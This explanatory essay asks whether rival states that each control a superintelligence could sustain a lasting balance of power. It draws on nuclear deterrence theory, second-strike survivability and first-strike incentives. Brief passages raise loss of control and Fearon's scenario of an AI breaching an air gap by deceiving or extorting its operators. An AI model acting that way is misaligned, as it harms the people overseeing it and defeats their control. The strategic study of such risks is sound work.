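# Whether several nations, each commanding its own superintelligence, could keep a lasting balance of power

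## Several states, each with a superintelligence under its control

In a balance of power among superintelligent states, two or more rival countries would each command a superintelligence, and none could overpower the rest. A superintelligence, which nobody has yet built, is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including weapons design, military planning and the research that produces better AI. This balance would resemble the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and never fought each other directly. Strategists and AI researchers disagree about whether such rivals could settle into a similar standoff and how long it would last.

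The scenario assumes that more than one state has superintelligence and that these states can control it if they build it with care, meaning that it reliably follows their orders. It also assumes that no state has a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to disarm or dominate all the others.

The assumption that each state controls its superintelligence is a large one that many researchers would dispute, but it helps isolate the effects of rivalry. Loss of control (an AI acting against its holders' wishes in a way they can no longer correct) remains possible, because a state that could build a controlled superintelligence in ten careful years may fail to do so in two hurried ones. The scenario also assumes that governments are in command. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* points out that private firms are currently the largest source of AI innovation and that it is still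 unsettled whether firms or the state should govern the technology.

EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, defines the term as superiority sufficient for complete world domination, and notes that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. The early nuclear age shows how large that difference can be. In 1951 the United States had 428 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union 25, according to Michael Gerson's history of the period in Colby and Gerson's collection *Strategic Stability* (2013). Readers of KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post, argued about whether even the earlier American monopoly was a decisive advantage. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory,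 army and industry to Germany.

A balance of power does not require the states to be equal. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that a country that lost the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that performs at or above human level across most kinds of work) but kept a working nuclear arsenal would lose proxy wars and much of its influence abroad, but could still defend its own territory. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that a state must convert AGI into wealth, weapons and influence at an acceptable cost, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable. That is less reassuring for superintelligence, which might do much of the conversion itself.

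A world is multipolar if several powers can resist one another, and unipolar if a single power can overrule all others. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay, more strictly counts an outcome as multipolar only if no nation gains a decisive strategic advantage before the end of this century. Its author gives that outcome about 25 percent, against 17 percent for a unipolar world and 58 percent for existential catastrophe. These are one person's guesses, and the four scenarios behind the 25 percent are more instructive than the figure. In one, the nuclear powers pool all frontier AI in a single project. In another, they catch a state cheating and force it into such a project. In a third, the leader in AI gives its advantage away. In the last, a standoff of mutual sabotage ends in a treaty that AIs enforce. None of the four is a standing balance between independent rivals,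 which is the harder case.

### The job a singleton could do

If people want every superintelligence, not just the first, to obey humans permanently, careful builders are not enough. Someone hurried or malicious will eventually be able to build another, and an uncontrolled superintelligence in one country could endanger all the others. Somebody has to be able to stop that project or contain the superintelligence it produces.

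The usual name for an authority with that power is a "singleton", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) describes it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over matters such as taxation and territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine and a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself. All of them can solve global coordination problems, including dangerous arms races. One reader in the discussion under KatjaGrace's post suggested that a singleton AI with a big enough head start in hardware could police a rogue project without attacking any people, either by sabotaging it or by letting it finish and containing the result.

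The drawback of a singleton is that everything depends on one authority. When a state adopts a ruinous system today, its neighbors may overtake it, some of its people may leave, and better ideas may arrive from abroad. Bostrom observes that these protections would not operate in a bad singleton, so if it went wrong, the whole civilization would too.

A balance of rivals would keep those protections, but no state in it could order another to stop. If one country's laboratory cuts corners on safety, the others can bargain, threaten, sabotage, attack or prepare to survive the consequences. The nuclear balance mainly had to keep rivals from conquering or destroying each other. A balance among superintelligent states has to do that and also keep any of them from releasing a system that nobody can control. Two states might be safe from each other's armies and still both be exposed to an accident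 in either one's data centers.

A balance of power can also be hard to distinguish from a singleton. If rival superintelligences enforced a treaty that no party could break, the arrangement would come close to the self-enforcing code on Bostrom's list, even though several governments survived under it.

### What the nuclear balance rests on

Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by making the act look worse than holding back. A state can deter an attack through punishment, by threatening terrible harm in return, or through denial, by arranging its defenses so that the attack would fail. Nuclear deterrence has relied mostly on punishment because no defense could reliably stop enough warheads.

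Gerson traces the theory to two books from 1946. Bernard Brodie argued that atomic bombs mainly threatened cities, and that victory would be worthless if the other side could retaliate in kind. William Borden expected each side to target the other's bombs, in a war between air bases that a well-planned surprise attack could decide. If Borden was right, such an attack might prevent the retaliation Brodie relied on.

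Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, and not on matching a rival's weapons. A commentator had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the owner spread the bombers over ten sites and put them in very strong shelters, the chance of one surviving would be about one in a million.

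Survival is also only one of six requirements on his list. A retaliatory force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, obtain and transmit a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defenses there, and destroy targets despite shelters and evacuation. An attacker who can reliably defeat the force at any one of these points need not defeat it at the others.

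A small game with invented numbers shows how vulnerable forces endanger both sides. Two states, A and B, are in a crisis, and each chooses whether to wait or strike. Both have vulnerable forces, so whichever strikes first destroys most of the other's weapons. Peace is worth 0 and ruin −100, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −100, −20 |
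| A strikes | −20, −100 | −60, −60 |

Neither state wants this war. If A is sure that B will wait, A does best to wait too. But if A thinks B will strike with probability *p*, waiting is worth −100*p* to A, and striking is worth −20(1 − *p*) − 60*p*, or −20 − 40*p*. Striking is better once *p* exceeds one third. B can make the same calculation, and A knows it, so each side's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

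If both states have forces that are sure to survive an attack and retaliate, every cell in which either one strikes becomes −100, −100. Waiting is still worth −100*p* to A, but striking is worth −100 whatever B does. Striking first is therefore never better than waiting, even if A is certain that B will attack.

A state may strike first out of opportunity as well as fear. Van Evera, in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, distinguishes preemptive war, which a state starts because it expects its rival to strike, from opportunistic war, which it starts because striking first wins. If A valued disarming B at +10 instead of −20 in the table above, A would strike however peaceful B seemed. Both motives disappear when each state can still retaliate after being struck first.

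Secure forces support two kinds of stability. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. Arms-race stability means that neither side can gain a decisive lead by building more or faster. In a chapter of Colby and Gerson's collection, James Acton links the two, arguing that states enlarge their arsenals partly because they fear a rival would profit from using its weapons first. He also cautions that crisis stability requires technically secure weapons but that these are not enough, since pressure, bad advice or misperception can still push a leader to strike.

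Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. It depends on neither side being able to disarm the other, so a state is safer when its enemy's retaliatory force is safe. This conclusion surprised people at the time. Schelling recalls in the foreword to the same collection that Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, told the Senate he was pleased to see the Soviets building invulnerable systems of retaliation. When some questioned why he did not prefer an enemy open to attack, McNamara answered that the Soviets could not think of attacking unless they believed themselves vulnerable. The treaty against missile defenses was based on similar reasoning, since a shield is most useful to a state that has already struck and faces a weakened reply.

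All of this assumes that the victim would retaliate. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* uses the game of Chicken to show the difficulty with that assumption. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if they fight, while a state that attacks a rival who gives way gets 4 and leaves the rival 2. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either side would do better by attacking if the other then gave way. Peace seems to require leaders who respond rationally to threats but are irrational enough to carry out their own. A common answer is that no attacker can count on the victim's restraint, and that when whole cities are at stake, even a modest chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. This is reasonable, but it depends on the psychology of human leaders.

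MAD also took a long time to develop. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War* divides the period by what each side's forces could do, and dates mutual deterrence only from 1968. Before that came an American monopoly, a "delicate balance" from 1953 to 1961 in which each side could hope to disarm the other by striking first, and a period of American superiority. Gerson shows that American war plans during the delicate balance relied on launching first if a Soviet attack looked imminent. A panel that advised President Eisenhower in 1955 foresaw the coming stalemate, thought it would be unstable and "fraught with danger", and urged the government to stay ahead for as long as it could. The panel's forecast of instability now looks too gloomy, but its preference for staying ahead is a more worrying precedent, because a state that leads in AI may prefer its lead to any balance.

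### Before and after superintelligence, and how long is lasting

Arguments about AI and deterrence often treat two periods as one. Before any state has superintelligence, each fears that a rival will build it first, and may threaten or sabotage the rival's project to stop that. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence by sabotage, applies mainly to this period. Once several states have superintelligence, each has to fear what its rivals' systems can already do and what they will be able to do next year. A conclusion about one period may not hold in the other. For example, saboteurs who could cripple a data center guarded by humans might fail against one defended by a superintelligence.

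In the period between the two, one state has the technology and its rivals do not. CNAS treats this as the third of four phases for AGI: both the United States and China pursue it, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. The boundaries between phases might be unclear if nobody can tell exactly when AGI has arrived. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers debating whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous time before AGI or from the race itself.

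A balance can form only if the world gets through the period when one state is ahead. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* calls it implausible that several groups would hold a decisive strategic advantage at different moments without using it to entrench themselves. So the period has to be short, or the leader has to be unable or unwilling to exploit its advantage. The nearest precedent is America's nuclear monopoly, which lasted about four years according to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The United States did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union, but it may have lacked the means, which limits the value of the comparison.

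A balance of power could be called lasting if it held for decades, for a century, or indefinitely. Nuclear deterrence has held for a little under sixty years, if mutual deterrence began in 1968. Decades might be enough for superintelligent rivals too, if they used the time to reach a settlement that could replace the balance. A century is a harder standard to meet. If the hazard rate (the chance that the balance breaks in a given year, if it has lasted until then) is a constant 1 percent, the balance has about a 67 percent chance of surviving forty years and a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred. Indefinite survival is the hardest standard, and permanent human control would require it if nothing ever replaced the balance. Bostrom thinks that a singleton might be perpetually stable, given good enough surveillance and security technology. A balance would have to be that stable too, or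 last until something that stable replaced it.

In late 2026 the world is still in the earlier period, and the contest is mainly between the United States and China. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing clusters, by performance, in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. In August 2026 CNAS judged that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but was not yet the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In September CNAS (2026) described a continuing American debate over whether to restrict China's access to advanced chips and how to regulate increasingly capable Chinese open-source models.

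The main disagreement about whether a balance could hold is over how much of nuclear deterrence would survive. Goldstein and Salib argue that if AGI leaves nuclear retaliation intact, the winner of the race to build it will not rule the world. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls faith in deterrence a delusion, arguing that in a winner-takes-all race, more chips and bigger models only bring disaster closer.

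## Whether each state could still retaliate after an attack

Whether nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence depends mainly on whether a state could still launch a second strike, meaning retaliate after being attacked. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who wrote about AI and mutual assured destruction for *Foreign Affairs*, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that an attacker could prevent a second strike by destroying the rival's weapons, stopping anyone from ordering their use, or intercepting them in flight. An attacker could also combine these methods, so that even if each was imperfect, one could make up for the failures of another.

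*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race to AGI, assumes that the winner will dominate the loser in every domain, leaving the loser with no credible threat of retaliation. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue more cautiously in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in capability that undermined nuclear retaliation.

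### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Nuclear weapons on submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater. An AI might do better by combining faint signals from many sensors, including sonar, satellites, and magnetic detectors that can pick up a steel hull.

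*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how a state might track another state's submarines. Radar satellites would look for the surface wakes that moving submarines leave in some conditions. Other satellites would send down laser pulses, which in clear weather might reveal even a stationary submarine within about 200 meters of the surface. Because satellites would spot submarines only occasionally, underwater drones would then have to follow each one continuously.

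The drones are probably the weakest part of this plan. Winter-Levy points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that most drones can't operate for long and can communicate covertly only over short distances, and that covering the oceans would require placing sensors in waters where the rival could destroy them. A superintelligence might design better drones, but the rival's superintelligence could design quieter hulls, jam the sensors, or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

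A state could also make its submarine patrols less predictable by choosing routes with a physical randomizing device. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, warn that AI may be able to infer secrets from information that nobody thought to protect, such as patterns in how a navy operates. But even a superintelligence could not predict a coin toss made in private, at least until the order goes out, as the political scientist James Fearon notes in an essay in Perry World House's collection. He also passes on a suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, states could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies.

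To prevent retaliation by submarine, an attacker would need a near-perfect chance of sinking each one. Suppose a state has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each one, independently of the others. The chance of sinking all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, leaving about a 40 percent chance that at least one survives. If the attacker has a 99 percent chance against each submarine, the chance of a survivor is still about 10 percent. To get that below 1 percent, the attacker needs about a 99.9 percent chance against each. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so one survivor might be enough to make the attack disastrous for the attacker.

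Russia and China also put missiles on trucks, which hide under bridges, in tunnels and beneath netting. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. If an AI narrowed down each truck's location, the attacker would have less ground to bombard. Doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area it could have reached since it was last seen, at least in open country. Faster trucks would help even a state with inferior technology, as would decoys and netting. Continuous surveillance would make speed useless, but perhaps not tunnels and decoys.

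These forces are much easier to destroy in peacetime. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* points out that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, most of their submarines in port, and most of their bombers at known airfields. A surprise attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea and hit everything else quickly. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while Pimpale estimates that leaders would need more than fifteen to assess the warning and order retaliation. The attack could therefore destroy missiles in silos, whose positions are known, before leaders could launch them. States could keep more of their forces dispersed at all times, but this would cost more and cause more accidents.

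### Intercepting the weapons that survive

An attacker with a good missile defense would not need to destroy every enemy weapon in its first strike. But the defense would have to detect the launches, tell warheads from decoys, and hit objects traveling at around twenty times the speed of sound, all in less than half an hour. The United States has 44 interceptors designed for this. By Pimpale's figures, each has about a 55 percent chance of success, so the United States could expect to stop about 24 warheads if it fired one interceptor at each and wasted none on decoys.

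Even a superb missile defense could fail against one surviving submarine. If the submarine launched 200 warheads and the defense had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, two would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be only about 13 percent. A defense that destroyed missiles soon after launch, before they released their warheads, would face fewer targets, but it would need interceptors already in orbit to do this reliably.

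The usual objection is cost. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, the rival can overwhelm the attacker's defenses by building more missiles, for less than the attacker would spend on interceptors to stop them. Pimpale argues that AI could reverse this ratio by automating the design, testing and paperwork that make aerospace hardware expensive. If interceptors cost $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, building more interceptors would make sense.

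Pimpale's evidence supports a smaller saving. At the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development took 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration another 21 to 22 percent. If AI eliminated both, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would require similar savings in manufacturing and purchased parts. He gives one example where this looks possible, a navigation device for satellites that sells for more than $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Superintelligence combined with automated factories might reduce costs much further than he assumes, since his scenario requires neither.

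Pimpale thinks a superpower could eventually afford about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, states that the United States would need more than 1,600 to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, because most would be over the wrong part of the Earth when the missile was launched. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could destroy about sixty such missiles launched together, and fewer if the missiles accelerated faster. That might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a very successful first strike, but it would not stop the hundreds in an intact Russian or Chinese arsenal.

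A rival would also see the constellation going up and could respond by adding missiles and decoys, or by using hypersonic weapons that change course unpredictably. It could also stop relying on missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles, and Fearon suggests that a state facing near-perfect defenses could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance. Superintelligence would help an attacker find these devices, but the attacker would have to find every one to prevent retaliation.

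Goldstein and Salib describe a more desperate option, in which a state threatens to detonate a hidden nuclear stockpile in a remote part of its own territory, hoping that the resulting nuclear winter would ruin the attacker too. Missile defense would be useless against this because the state would launch no missiles, but the threat is hard to believe unless the state already expects to be destroyed.

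### Cutting off the order to retaliate

Surviving weapons do not deter anyone if nobody can order their use. The American system for commanding nuclear forces consists of more than 150 smaller systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries have bunkers about 700 meters underground, which would probably survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Better intelligence would not help an attacker destroy them. An attacker would have a better chance with a cyberattack that blocked orders or blinded the early-warning system.

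Communications matter so much because many weapons may depend on them. In the earlier example, each of the ten submarines was 95 percent likely to sink, which left a 40 percent chance of retaliation. If the submarines can fire only on an order sent through one network, and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of disabling it regardless of how many submarines sink, the chance of retaliation falls to 4 percent. Adding submarines could not raise it above 10 percent, the chance that the network survives.

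| Submarines at sea | Chance that at least one survives | Chance of retaliation if all depend on the network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 4% |
| 20 | 64% | 6% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |

A state could lose its ability to retaliate if all its submarines share a weakness in concealment. Suppose it has ten submarines, and an attacker sinks every one it finds. If each has an independent 95 percent chance of being found, the chance that at least one survives is about 40 percent. If a new sensor instead has a 95 percent chance of revealing all ten and a 5 percent chance of revealing none, the chance that any survives falls to 5 percent, although each submarine is still 95 percent likely to sink. A state is therefore safer with several different kinds of weapons and communications than with a large number of one kind. Its superintelligence could search for weaknesses that its forces share, but a rival's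 superintelligence would be searching for them too.

One remedy is to let weapons fire without an order from the capital. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be gone. Goldstein and Salib note that in the United States only the president is publicly known to have authority to launch, and that the country could give this power to more people if assassination by drone became a serious danger. In the example, submarines that would certainly fire without orders raise the chance of retaliation back to 40 percent. All these measures make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely.

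States can also protect the networks themselves. Fearon recommends more rigorous air-gapping, which means keeping a computer physically disconnected from outside networks, and printed tables of random codes for authenticating messages. Air gaps help, but they can be breached. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, probably reached disconnected computers on a USB drive. Fearon also imagines an AI that gets past the air gap by deceiving or extorting the system's operators, and says he does not know what a state could do about it.

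An attacker could not test its malware on the real networks without risking discovery and perhaps war, so it would have to rely on a model of a system that its rival had kept secret. Even if the malware worked, its effects would probably be temporary, but that may be enough for an attacker that needs only a few more hours. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the realistic use of such an attack is to delay retaliation while other forces hunt down the surviving weapons.

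### Weapons nobody has foreseen

A superintelligence might find a method that is not on any current list. Pruet and colleagues point out that CRISPR, a gene-editing method, and quantum algorithms for breaking encryption both surprised scientists. A similar discovery might make submarines visible or electronics unreliable, and nobody can say now what it would require.

Fearon objects that if we assume an AI can do anything physics allows, no policy can protect against it and the discussion becomes pointless. He proposes that an AI cannot break physical laws, predict truly hidden random choices, or forecast complicated events without the necessary information, and that its designs must pass through factories and military organizations before they affect a war. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Fearon cites, goes further and argues that combining sensor data well enough for a disarming strike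 may be computationally intractable even for very advanced AI. That may be too strong, because intractability results often concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and an attacker might settle for a good approximation. Winter-Levy also declines to go as far as Geist.

The limit on factories and organizations may be the least reliable, because a superintelligence could automate much of the work. The defender also faces delays. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, the next American nuclear-missile submarine, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class is meant to serve until late in the century. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. In that case, before the last of the twelve submarines goes on its first patrol, detection science would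 be fifty years beyond what planners had expected by the end of that submarine's service life.

A state's best protection against surprises is probably to keep several unrelated means of retaliation, since a discovery that exposed submarines might not expose trucks or smuggled bombs. Its superintelligence could also look for dangerous discoveries before a rival made them. But *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* cautions that a weakness, once found, may have no credible fix.

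### Mutual vulnerability or a strategic monopoly

Fearon concludes that mutual nuclear vulnerability would remain even with AGI or superintelligence. To end it, a state would need either a successful disarming strike or a nearly perfect defense. In a disarming strike, thousands of uncertain steps would have to work the first time, against an enemy trying to make them fail. No state could rehearse the whole operation, so Fearon doubts that even an AI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success.

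If he is right, greater wealth and better armies would have limited value against a nuclear state. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has a tiny economy, but it can accept a very high risk of nuclear war to prevent an invasion because its government's survival is at stake.

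In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) argues more broadly that the first state to use AGI in war would gain less than many people expect. Competent enemies make themselves unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence that could identify the best gamble available would sometimes lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the Allies about the location of the main attack. If French and British commanders had realized sooner where it was coming, they could have cut off the attacking army. Enemies also adapt, as both armies in Ukraine have done by using nets and jammers against drones. And an army can replace its losses only as fast as factories allow.

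Much of Weisiger's evidence comes from wars in which humans had months or years to adapt, so it applies best to superintelligent rivals that are closely matched. His treatment of nuclear weapons is also less convincing than Fearon's. He says these weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop. That is true today, but people disagree about whether AI would change it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in many contests, for example with a cyberweapon that destroyed critical infrastructure, but their nuclear deterrents would remain intact. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and could impose its will on its rivals. The paper suggests that transparent oceans, the ability to locate all mobile launchers, or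 an effective missile defense might help a state gain such a monopoly, and it compares a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. It treats a monopoly as a serious possibility but does not show how a state would overcome each of the obstacles that Fearon describes.

Pimpale describes some of those steps. He thinks cost has been the main obstacle, and that an AI leader could build satellites, precise missiles and interceptors together, so that no single system had to be perfect. In his longer assessment, he estimates that this would take two to five years once the lead was large enough. The defender could respond, but the attacker would improve its systems faster.

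This is a plausible account of a leader against a laggard. It is much weaker when both states have superintelligence, because the leader's advantage in Pimpale's account comes from costs falling for only one side. If costs fell for both, the attacker would still have to find nearly all the defender's weapons at once, without a rehearsal, while the defender would need only a few to get through. This is the best reason to expect the ability to retaliate to survive in a balance of power. It is not a guarantee, because states with equal AI may have unequal manufacturing capacity, and one may make a crucial discovery a year before the other.

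Winter-Levy describes the danger as a race between AI's progress and the rival's ability to adapt. The rival would notice thousands of new satellites, but it might not notice that an AI had learned to find its launchers in data the attacker already collected. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people commonly acknowledge, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. These partial advantages never gave the United States a reliable way to disarm the Soviet Union. Two superintelligences might produce many more periods of partial advantage, and deterrence would have to survive all of them.

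A state might also be tempted to strike first even if it could not destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Many academic strategists think that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal would achieve little, since the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long put more value on limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. AI could help a first strike limit damage further without ever making it safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that even unfounded fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise warns that merely appearing able to find a rival's nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence.

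### Retaliating without nuclear weapons

A state that doubted its nuclear forces could look for other ways to punish an attacker. Cyberattacks are an obvious option because they need no missiles, but a cyber arsenal may be easier to disarm. Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate committee that AGI might make possible a "splendid first cyber strike" that completely disabled the victim's ability to respond in kind (The Washington Times, 2025). A cyber arsenal depends partly on secret access to the enemy's computers, and a superintelligence could eliminate much of it by securing those computers. Weisiger observes that even Russia has not disabled Ukrainian society with cyberattacks, though it has every reason to use its full capability.

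Biological weapons would be easier to hide and deliver. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* lists an engineered pathogen among the last resorts of a state whose missiles no longer worked. The pathogen might infect the state's own people and neutral countries. Fearon doubts that anyone could target one precisely, because people vary genetically and the immune system is complex. An attacker's superintelligence might also produce a vaccine in advance. The more contagious the weapon, the more dangerous an accident or theft would be during decades of peace.

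A state could use autonomous weapons to threaten more selective punishment. Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones smuggled deep into the country, and a state could hide machines near its rival's power stations, data centers or leaders. A threat to attack these targets may be more believable than a threat to kill millions of people, because carrying it out is less likely to lead to total destruction. But hidden drones are also well suited to a surprise attack, so a rival that found some would have reason to assume one was planned.

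Each of these forms of retaliation can deter an attacker only if it would hurt something the attacker values. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that an AI could restore itself from backups and might accept losing 99 percent of its own side if the enemy lost everything. The essay's author replies that democratic governments would care much more about their citizens, but worries that leaders could become more reckless once machines did their citizens' work. Where humans still command the superintelligences, deterrence depends on what those humans fear losing. Leaders who felt safe in deep bunkers and could rebuild an automated economy might be harder to deter than Cold War leaders were.

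A new weapon also has to be believable. People have seen what nuclear weapons do, but few can picture an attack by autonomous machines that a superintelligence designed. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that strategic studies has no body of thought on AI as rich as nuclear deterrence theory, so rivals might also disagree about what a threat meant. A state could demonstrate a new weapon on its own territory, but the demonstration might help its rival build a defense. This risk is especially serious for cyberweapons, because a rival that learns of a flaw can repair it.

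Threats that a state has never demonstrated could still deter attackers somewhat. An attacker planning to disarm a superintelligent rival would have to consider that the rival might have spent years secretly preparing to retaliate. If the attacker would strike only when almost certain of success, even a modest suspicion of this might prevent the attack. But a state with no secret weapons could make the same claims as a state with many, and an attacker might dismiss both as bluffing. States would therefore have good reason to keep some visible nuclear forces even if they trusted their newer weapons more.

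## When attacking first looks better than waiting

A state may attack a rival that it is not sure of disarming if it thinks that waiting is even more dangerous. Let *d* be the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's ability to retaliate, *V* the prize for success, *R* the cost of suffering retaliation, and *q* the chance that the rival will strike if the state waits. To keep things simple, suppose that being struck first also costs *R*. Striking is then worth *dV* − (1 − *d*)*R* and waiting is worth −*qR*, so striking is better when

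*dV* + *qR* > (1 − *d*)*R*

The right side is the expected loss from retaliation. The two terms on the left represent opportunity and fear, the motives that Van Evera distinguishes.

A state with nothing to fear (*q* = 0) would attack only if *d* exceeded *R*/(*R* + *V*). If the harm from retaliation is 100 and the prize is worth 10, the state would have to be about 91 percent sure of disarming its rival. If the prize is also worth 100, it would need to be only 50 percent sure. This is worrying because a leader might value the prize very highly, believing that the winner would rule permanently or at least never face a rival superintelligence again.

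Fear of being attacked further reduces how sure a state must be of disarming its rival before it strikes first. With a prize of 10 and a loss of 100 from retaliation, the condition for striking first becomes *q* > 1 − 1.1*d*. A state that is 80 percent sure of disarming its rival (*d* = 0.8) would therefore strike if it put the chance of being attacked (*q*) above 12 percent.

Schelling's reciprocal fear can then turn a small risk of attack into a large one. Suppose two governments use this condition, and neither knows how confident the other is in its own first strike. Both know only the odds in this table, whose numbers are invented.

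| Government's confidence that its strike would disarm the rival | Chance that a government is this confident | It strikes if it puts the chance of being attacked above |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0% (it strikes anyway) |
| 87% | 10% | 4% |
| 80% | 15% | 12% |
| 70% | 20% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 56% |

Each government at first faces a 5 percent chance that the other will strike no matter what. That is enough to make a government with 87 percent confidence strike too, which raises the chance of attack to 15 percent. At 15 percent, a government with 80 percent confidence would also strike, which raises the chance to 30 percent. At 30 percent, so would a government with 70 percent confidence, which raises the chance to 50 percent. The process stops there, because the remaining governments would strike only if the chance were above 56 percent. The chance that at least one of the two strikes is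 then 75 percent.

Now suppose governments in the second row are 85 percent confident instead of 87. They would strike only if they put the chance of being attacked above 6.5 percent. The initial 5 percent is below that threshold, so the process would never start, and the chance that at least one government strikes would be about 10 percent. A small change in the security of retaliatory forces, in either direction, can therefore greatly change the chance of war. For example, a somewhat better sensor for finding submarines would make those forces less secure.

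Leaders' beliefs drive this process, so an unfounded fear can be as dangerous as an accurate one, as Karl Mueller points out in Perry World House's collection. Fearon doubts that even an AI could estimate a strike's chance of success, which gives a sober leader a reason to hold back. This is only partly reassuring, because that leader cannot be sure that the rival's leader is sober too.

Peace is still possible if each side can reassure the other. In the earlier crisis game, for example, A and B each do best to wait if they are sure the other will wait too. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, classifies a nuclear standoff of this kind as a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if each trusts the others to stay at their posts. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, so reassurance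 is useless.

### Why states fight when both would prefer a deal

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so there is usually some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. First, states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. Second, they may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain.

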